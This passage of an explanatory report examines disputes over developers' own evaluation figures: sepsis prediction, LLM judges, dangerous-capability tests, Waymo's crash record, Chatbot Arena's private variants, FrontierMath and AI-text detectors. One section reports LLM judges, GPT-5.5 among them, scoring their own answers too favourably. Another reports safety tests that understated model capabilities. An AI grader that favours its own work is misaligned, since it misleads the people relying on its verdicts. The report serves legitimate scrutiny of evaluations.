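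Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

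The complaint about the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms. But a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on one. The 183 patients do come from the study itself, and they were 7% of those with sepsis.

The gap arose mainly because the two sides had counted different things, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Doctors sometimes miss sepsis, so this definition left out some of the patients who most needed an alert. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for spotting patients whom a doctor was already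 treating. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

Outside tests of the old model varied widely, so the Michigan figure alone doesn't settle how well it worked. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget reports that a review of outside tests of Epic's tools found an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Results in Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 were possible, but a typical hospital could expect much lower ones.

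Epic has since replaced the model with a new version, released in 2022. It began work on that version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients.

This time the developer's figures held up. Epic's own tests of the new version gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. The new version still raises many false alarms: at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more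 than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model.

The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference to the model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in one health system and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A developer free to choose the definition could therefore report an AUC up to 0.09 higher without saying anything false.

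### AI judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use an AI model to grade long answers, and that model may come from the same company as the product being tested. A referee of the NYU Langone study pointed out this overlap in HealthBench. It can raise a developer's score even if the developer does nothing dishonest.

Feng and colleagues, whose physicians preferred OpenEvidence to the GPT, Gemini and Claude models it was compared with, also used those three models as judges. Each model saw the same pairs of answers as the physicians, without product names, and compared them on the same five measures, such as accuracy and completeness. The researchers then checked how closely each model's ranking of the four products matched the physicians'.

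They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four products make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Averaged over the five measures, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Five measures give 30 pairs, so if there were no ties, GPT-5.5's rankings matched the physicians' order on 12 pairs and reversed it on 18. The average for a panel of all three judges was −0.067, or 14 pairs matched and 16 reversed.

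GPT-5.5 overrated its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while physicians had ranked it last on all five measures. Combining its scores with those of two other judges did not solve the problem. This calls into question the NYU Langone researchers' switch to a panel of three judges from the same three companies.

These numbers should be read cautiously, though. With only four products, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.33. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so a judge could score lower just for reversing a near tie. The judges also mostly agreed with the physicians about which product was best. They had a simple prompt and very little time to reason, so a carefully calibrated judge might do better.

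A model that judges its own answer and gives it a high score is not necessarily showing favoritism, because the answer might be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers, and counts only the excess as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at wrong answers instead. A judge that cannot solve a hard problem may approve its own wrong answer because it cannot detect the error, so the paper tests whether the judge approves that answer more readily than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

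Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having LLM judges score selections that models had made rather than text they had written. When the judges did not know who had made the selections, the self-preference disappeared. The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was their own or someone else's, while holding quality constant. The judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as someone else's.

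Hiding the labels is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, but it may not be enough for written answers. Feng and colleagues had hidden them, and GPT-5.5 still favored its own answers. It may have recognized its own style, or it may favor the kind of answer it writes. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than the competing answer in 83% of comparisons, while the physicians tended to prefer longer ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies that adjust for quality and still find judges favoring models from their own family, so having an older model grade a newer one does not avoid the problem. A judge from a company with no product in the test would be better, provided somebody has checked its grades against those of human experts.

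### Safety tests, where a low score looks good

Developers normally want high scores, but in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a low score suits them better because it suggests that they can release the model without expensive safeguards. Testers can also easily get a low score by accident if they give the model poor tools or too few attempts.

Several companies' own tests have understated what their models can do. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when it counted single attempts, and about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its Claude models on part of RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better tools, success on one set rose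 from 5% to 100%. These cases don't prove that the companies were trying to get low scores, but the errors all lowered the scores, which suited the companies.

Even when a score is accurate, the developer still has to explain why it means the model is safe enough. Chan describes an early case in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages and reported no statistically significant effect. It had required stronger evidence from each stage, as testers should when they run several separate tests, because one result may look significant by chance. Chan objected that the stages were parts of a single task. By his account, the combined improvement was significant for people who already had some expertise.

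OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model also did not say what result would have changed the company's judgment. OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. On the four biology tests it reported, o3 scored close to the maximum on one and equaled or beat human experts on the other three. Google DeepMind likewise judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its danger level, and published six multiple-choice results without human scores for comparison.

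The companies can reasonably argue that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so a model can beat experts on a written test and still be of little use to a would-be attacker. But if high scores on these tests are not evidence of danger, the tests cannot provide much reassurance either, and the developer is relying on its own judgment.

In its February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had scored close to the maximum on most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the next danger level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

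That answers part of the criticism, because readers can see the basis for the decision and disagree with it. However, it makes the conflict of interest more important. The 16 people probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any outsider, but they worked for the company that would have faced stricter requirements if they had said yes.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a self-assessment that outsiders can check much more fully. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles driven through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

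Outsiders can check Waymo's crash count. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and publishes the reports. Waymo also publishes its own list of crashes with the matching federal report numbers, so anyone can look for missing ones. The mileage is harder to confirm because it comes from Waymo, although the company must also report miles to regulators in California. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was, which would barely affect a gap this large.

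Estimating the human crash rate involves more judgment. Waymo's researchers start from police-recorded crashes and estimates of how far people drive, then adjust the rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo's cars operate. They also add crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of all injury crashes. An outsider can redo the calculation without that last step, which lowers the human rate by 32% and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The lower figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, since Waymo has to report minor injuries that human drivers often don't.

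Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo helped write it and supplied the mileage, but the company had much less control over who filed a claim.

The distance Waymo has analyzed is still too short to support strong conclusions about deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. One or two more or fewer fatal crashes could make Waymo's cars look far safer than human drivers or no safer at all.

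## Why are benchmark and leaderboard results disputed?

A chatbot developer can test many versions in private and publish only the best score, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes. The developer can also pay for a benchmark and see the questions, or compare the best of its many attempts with a rival's single attempt. All of these practices have led to public disputes. The published scores were mostly accurate, but people argued about what they meant after learning how developers had obtained them.

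### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor to its website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors write new questions every day, so a developer can't simply train a model to memorize the test. By 2025, Arena's ranking of models had become the best known in the industry.

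Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model *i* a strength π and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If model A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, then A is 1.5 times as strong as B and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, which makes A 2.25 times as strong as C. A should therefore win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of its votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena converts these strengths to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%.

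The calculation works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the votes were not, because Arena let some developers choose which scores to publish and gave them far more data than it gave others.

### Meta's 27 private variants

Singh and colleagues had records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most came from data that Arena had released, but Arena removes private tests before releasing data. To find those tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 more match-ups from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same developer, they attributed it to that developer. They acknowledge that this method is approximate, since a model can name the wrong developer.

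*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google over the three months. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The paper reports no private models from academic labs. Developers saw the scores of their private models, but Arena published scores only for models they then released. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta, but says that one provider tested 27 variants before releasing a single model, which took second place.

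Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear and that small labs may not have known they could.

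### How much does choosing the best score add?

A score based on a few thousand votes is partly luck, because a different few thousand voters would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, σ, measures the typical size of that luck. If a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score, the published score will on average be too high by

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)]

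where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The second factor, the average size of the largest draw, depends only on N:

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, if σ = 5 | In points, if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
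| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so variants. Testing 50 variants instead of 10 increases the excess by less than 50%.

LMArena itself estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table if the standard error was about 5 points. An 11-point lead implies an expected win rate of 51.6% against an equally good opponent, instead of 50%. No user would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

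Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect. They report in their summary that testing 10 variants gained about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text that 20 variants gained about 50. The organizers correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores, which determined the result. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce in a few thousand votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants, and a developer that releases the best of ten truly different models has not inflated its score in the same way.

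The researchers also tried the tactic on the real leaderboard. Some of them work for Cohere, which develops language models, and they secretly submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't refute the researchers' argument that a developer allowed to publish only the higher-scoring copy can use noise to get a higher rank.

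### Luck and taste

The organizers' best argument was that a lucky early score fades after a model's release, because there is no reason to expect new votes to be as lucky as the first ones. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high and Arena pools them with the new ones. The excess should fall to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. If Arena discarded the old votes, the excess would disappear immediately. However, developers usually announce a model's rank at launch, when the excess is largest.

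New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' taste. A developer could test one variant that writes short, plain answers and another that is chatty and flattering. If visitors really prefer the second, the next 100,000 voters probably will too. Its score will accurately measure what Arena's visitors like, but will not show that the model is better at mathematics or makes fewer mistakes.

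Arena's organizers wrote that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping companies find their best model is good. That is reasonable if "best" means the model that Arena's visitors like most. But a hospital or law firm choosing a model would want to know whether the preferred answers were correct.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Arena's leaderboard. The version tested was an experimental one, optimized for conversation, which tended to write long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Meta disclosed in its announcement that this version was experimental, but many readers missed this. When Arena tested the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Luck is an implausible explanation for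 such a large gap, since even the best of 50 equally good variants should gain only about 11 points by chance.

Arena's *FAQ* says that its ranking can also adjust for an answer's style. The adjustment covers countable features, such as length and formatting, so it can reduce the advantage of long bulleted lists, but charm would be much harder to adjust for.

### Access to the voters' questions

Private testing also gives developers data, because companies that run their own models see every question Arena's visitors send to those models, and testing more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of match-ups, while no model from the small company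 Reka exceeded 3.3%. The organizers said they showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

One dispute was over which models count as open. Singh and colleagues wrote that open-source models had received about 9% of the data, and LMArena replied that the correct figure for open models was 40.9%. The researchers had counted only fully open-source models and put open-weight models like Llama in a separate group. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

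To find out how much the Arena data helped, the Cohere researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of one of Meta's small Llama models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On the knowledge test MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had improved their answers to Arena's questions without increasing their knowledge.

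The organizers objected that the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, instead of the live leaderboard with human voters. The researchers had defended their choice on the grounds that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with those on the leaderboard. But a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well on these questions. The experiment makes it plausible that developers gain from the data but doesn't show how many leaderboard points they gain. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

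Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, though it had officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena still counts a retired model's old results, even as the questions change. For instance, the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, but a retired model that was good at Russian could not benefit.

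### The critics' interests and Arena's

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has thirteen authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. A ninth was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the rest came from universities. Singh and colleagues disclosed that the study grew out of Cohere's experience, after one of its models seemed to get fewer votes than proprietary ones. The leaderboard's organizers pointed out that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than they had for OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately before this study, and the variants it submitted to the main leaderboard in early 2025 were part of their experiments.

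Cohere would benefit from a rule that restrained Meta and Google. But it was also well placed to notice the problem because, unlike a university researcher who had never submitted a model, it knew how many questions a developer gets to see.

Arena's commercial interests have grown since then. In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and promised that public models would get the same treatment "regardless of any commercial interest". It had raised $100 million that May and, by its own announcement, raised another $150 million in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a further round in October 2026, which valued the company at $3.1 billion, and annualized revenue of more than $100 million. The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round. Both part-owners of Arena have also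 invested in companies whose models it ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's income depends on how much its customers use the service. If private tests are part of what they pay for, a strict limit on the number of variants would cost Arena money. Because the public votes, Arena has less discretion than an evaluator that grades the answers itself, but it still decides which models to compare, which votes to filter out and which scores to keep private.

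### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five reforms. The most important were to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither and has instead tried to warn readers about scores that might still be inflated.

Under rules published that May, LMArena (2025) treated a score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The 10-model threshold made little sense, because the highest-scoring of 10 equally good variants is already expected to score 1.54 standard errors too high. Arena dropped the threshold in September. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the score of any model first tested anonymously is now "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but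 doesn't specify a number.

Arena now also publishes a list of retired models, as the researchers had asked, and says it typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing. A company that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which should prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already contained that rule.

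The latest version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants and get the results privately, limited only by the system's capacity. They can also withdraw an unreleased model before its test is finished. Such testing is now routine. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit" before its release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

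Outsiders may have less data to check than Arena once promised. In its May 2025 rules, Arena said it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. Its current policy says that it releases "a fraction of the data collected" and that anyone can use this data to audit the leaderboard. That fraction could still include all the leaderboard votes, but the policy doesn't say whether it does. Even all those votes would not show how many variants a developer had tried and rejected.

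### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

In the dispute over FrontierMath, OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with hundreds of new, very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25%.

On the same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Most readers learned of this support in January 2025, when an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

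Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He acknowledged that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to tell the contributors. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. For that test, Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

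A holdout set can reveal whether a developer has gained from seeing the answers. If a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions the developer has, but only 8% of equally hard problems whose solutions it lacks, the higher score is suspect. The developer could have caused such a gap without training on the answers, by scoring twenty versions of its software on the problems and keeping the best one, as a company can with private variants on Arena. But a 50-problem holdout set can detect only a large gap, because the standard error at a true rate of 25% is about 6 percentage points.

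OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Some people took this as proof that the December result had been false. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI had used an earlier collection of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one of 290.

The model was also different, because OpenAI had tuned the released version for everyday use and faster answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, confirmed that the public model was not the one it had tested, and that every public version used less computing power than the tested one. OpenAI had also said in December that the 25% came from using a very large amount of computing power, which lets a model work on each problem for longer or try it many times. Its chart had included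 a lower score, achieved with less computing power, that was close to what Epoch AI later found.

These differences are enough to explain the gap without any cheating. Outsiders can't work out how much each contributed, because OpenAI never released the December version. The announcement still gave many people a false impression, since they reasonably expected to be able to buy the model that had scored 25%.

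Epoch AI's mistake in 2024 was to let its sponsor decide when the public could learn about the sponsorship. It has since published conflict-of-interest statements with FrontierMath results, disclosing what OpenAI owns and which solutions OpenAI has seen. The affair has no bearing on what AI can do in mathematics today. FrontierMath later gained an even harder set of problems, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

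### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students. Grok 3 appeared to beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model on that test, by about 93% to 87%. OpenAI employees quickly pointed out that the two numbers measured different things. The 87% was the share of problems o3-mini-high got right on one try. Grok 3 had tried each problem 64 times, and xAI had counted its most common answer. The chart did not include a score calculated this way for o3-mini-high, and Grok 3 scored lower than OpenAI's model on single attempts.

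The method suits AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and wrong answers tend to scatter. Suppose a test has ten problems. On eight of them, a model gets the right answer in 60% of its attempts and gives various wrong answers in the rest. On the other two, it is right 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake. Its expected single-attempt score is (8 × 60% + 2 × 10%) / 10, or 50%. If its most common answer across 64 attempts is scored instead, it will almost certainly get the first eight problems right and the last two wrong, for a score of 80%.

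Either measure can be reported honestly. A student with one question cares about the result of a single attempt, while a laboratory with a valuable problem might pay for 64 attempts. But if a company uses one measure for its own model and the other for a rival's, the difference in scores reflects the computing used as well as the models.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. OpenAI had shown majority-of-64 scores for some of its models, though mainly to compare them with its own earlier models. His criticism of OpenAI was fair, but it did not justify xAI's chart. An independent commentator then drew a version of the chart that included the missing score.

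OpenAI's staff had the motive and the knowledge to find the flaw in xAI's chart, and they found it within days. But a company has little reason to attack a practice it uses itself. OpenAI had no obvious motive to campaign against private variants on Arena, and researchers from Cohere, a smaller competitor, counted them instead. Rivals are also unlikely to complain about a flaw that raises everyone's scores, such as old competition problems in the training data.

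Readers who followed the Grok 3 argument on X saw two accusations, both partly true, and had to wait for someone else to redraw the chart. The two companies could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing both scores for every model and the cost of each attempt.

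## How should the accuracy claims of detection tools be checked?

Companies that sell detection tools often advertise a single accuracy figure, such as 98% or 99%. But an AI-essay detector can either miss an AI-written essay or flag one that a student wrote herself, which is a false positive. The single figure combines both kinds of mistake, so a university can't tell from it how many innocent students the tool would flag.

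### What a 1% false positive rate means

Most detectors give each text a score and label it AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but lets more AI text through. According to *Who Writes What* (2025), the free detector Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23.2% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, but only 1.7% at 0.95.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of those. The false positive rate then makes a big difference:

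| False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% (90 of 990) | 98.1% |
| 4% | 900 | 360 | 29% (360 of 1,260) | 95.4% |

Accuracy differs by less than three points, but human-written essays make up three times as large a share of those flagged. A detector that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate on these essays.

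The result also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of essays that AI wrote. If AI had written only 100 of the 10,000 essays, the detector with the 1% false positive rate would flag 90 AI essays and 99 human ones. More than half of the flagged essays would then be written by humans, even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

Demonstrating a low false positive rate also takes a lot of human text. If a detector's true rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of checking 300 human essays without a false positive. A vendor therefore needs about 300 human essays with no false positives to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, or about 475 if there is one false positive. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 essays with no false positives. These numbers hold only if the essays are independent of one another and similar to the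 ones the customer will check.

### Setting every detector to the same rate

Comparing detectors at their makers' own thresholds can be misleading, because one company may have chosen a cautious threshold and another an aggressive one. In a calibrated test, the evaluator first sets every detector to the same false positive rate on text known to be human-written, then compares how much AI text each one catches.

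*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a simple way to set a detector's threshold for a target false positive rate. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 1%, the evaluator sorts the texts by score from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 990th score, so that at most ten texts score above it. The false positive rate on new texts may differ from the target, so the evaluator should also measure it on human texts that were not used to set the threshold.

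*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) helped to establish this approach. The researchers collected about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poetry, and had 11 language models write counterparts. With variations designed to fool detectors, the collection came to more than six million texts. The researchers set 12 detectors to a 5% false positive rate where possible. On unaltered AI text, Originality.ai detected 85.0%, the free detector Binoculars 79.6%, and GPTZero 66.5%. ZeroGPT's false positive rate was at least 16.9% at every threshold.

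These averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. GPTZero detected 99.4% of ChatGPT text and 97.1% of GPT-4 text, but only 38.8% of text from GPT-2, an old model that hardly any student would use. A university worried about ChatGPT in 2024 would have been wrong to reject GPTZero because of its average. Originality.ai, which had the best average, detected only 9.3% of AI-generated text after the researchers swapped some letters for lookalikes from other alphabets.

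Dugan and colleagues worked at universities and disclosed funding from a US intelligence research agency. They also opposed any use of detectors to punish people, which could have made them keener to find faults. But they released most of the data with labels, so the vendors could check the results.

### The Chicago test and GPTZero's objection

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, applied calibration to three leading commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, about half of them from novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. They then capped the false positive rate at various levels. The share of AI text that each detector missed varied with the model that wrote it:

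| Detector | Missed, with false positives capped at 0.5% | Missed, with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10–0.35% | 0.05–0.30% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged the same 14 human passages (0.71%) at every threshold the researchers tried between 0.1 and 0.9. Those passages apparently had the highest possible score, so no threshold could clear them without also clearing all the AI text. This would explain why GPTZero's 100% is so far from its result at 1%.

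GPTZero replied that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong number from its API, the average of the scores for individual sentences instead of the separate probability for the whole document. It added that the researchers had not contacted it. The objection is plausible, since the strange jump from 100% to under 3% suggests that the score was a poor fit for this kind of test. The obvious check is to repeat the test at the same caps with the document probability.

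GPTZero published a different test on the same texts, using each detector's default verdict. It reported one false positive for each detector. Of the 7,968 AI texts, GPTZero missed 52 and Pangram missed 85. GPTZero claimed to have surpassed Pangram, with "40% fewer errors". But it tested its own December 2025 version, apparently against verdicts Pangram had given months earlier, and it decided how to convert each company's labels, such as "mixed" or "possibly AI", into a yes or no. Even if these choices were fair, the difference is 33 texts out of nearly 8,000. The re-run is good evidence that GPTZero works far better than the 100% figure suggests, but it does little to show that GPTZero is better than Pangram.

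Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest. Their funding came from the University of Chicago and a Google research program, and Google made one of the AI models in the test but none of the detectors. Their test could overstate every detector's accuracy, because they set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, and those passages came from public datasets that the detectors may have seen in training. GPTZero says it trains on datasets of the same kinds of writing, though not explicitly on the dataset used in this test.

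Pangram (2025) advertises the Chicago result on a page about third-party evaluations. On the same page, it promotes a University of Maryland study of newspapers, which it describes as a collaboration with Microsoft and Pangram. Four of the study's co-authors were Pangram employees, according to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026). The study also used Pangram to estimate how much news AI had written, so it assumed that the detector was accurate and could not show that it was.

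### Tests on 2026 models

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human text consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. Each model wrote 99 passages from a basic prompt and another 99 imitating a particular author, after reading five samples of that author's work.

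| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Basic AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 | 53 (18%) |

Epoch AI used the detectors' default verdicts and did not equalize their false positive rates. This matters little when comparing Originality.ai with the others on the imitations, because it had a higher false positive rate and also missed more of them. A higher threshold would have reduced its false positives but made it miss even more imitations. Pangram's and GPTZero's results were too close to rank. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

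Zero false positives in 495 passages would normally support a false positive rate below about 0.6%. But each author contributed five passages, and a detector that misclassifies a writer's style may misclassify all five. Counting each of the 99 authors as one case supports only a rate below about 3%.

Academic papers have given less consistent results. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of five popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 computer security papers written before ChatGPT, along with AI-written versions of them. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two detectors did well until the researchers asked the AI to use more complex vocabulary. Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, concluded that "we really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions". A range this wide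 is little help in assessing any particular product, but it is a good reason not to judge a detector by the reputation of the others.

Calibrated tests have also become stricter. *NormDetect* (2026) compares 17 detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, down from 5% in the original RAID test. The threshold comes from 3,000 human-written documents, so only about three can score above it. Three unusual documents can therefore shift the threshold substantially, and testing at a much lower rate would require far more human text.

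### The vendors' published rates

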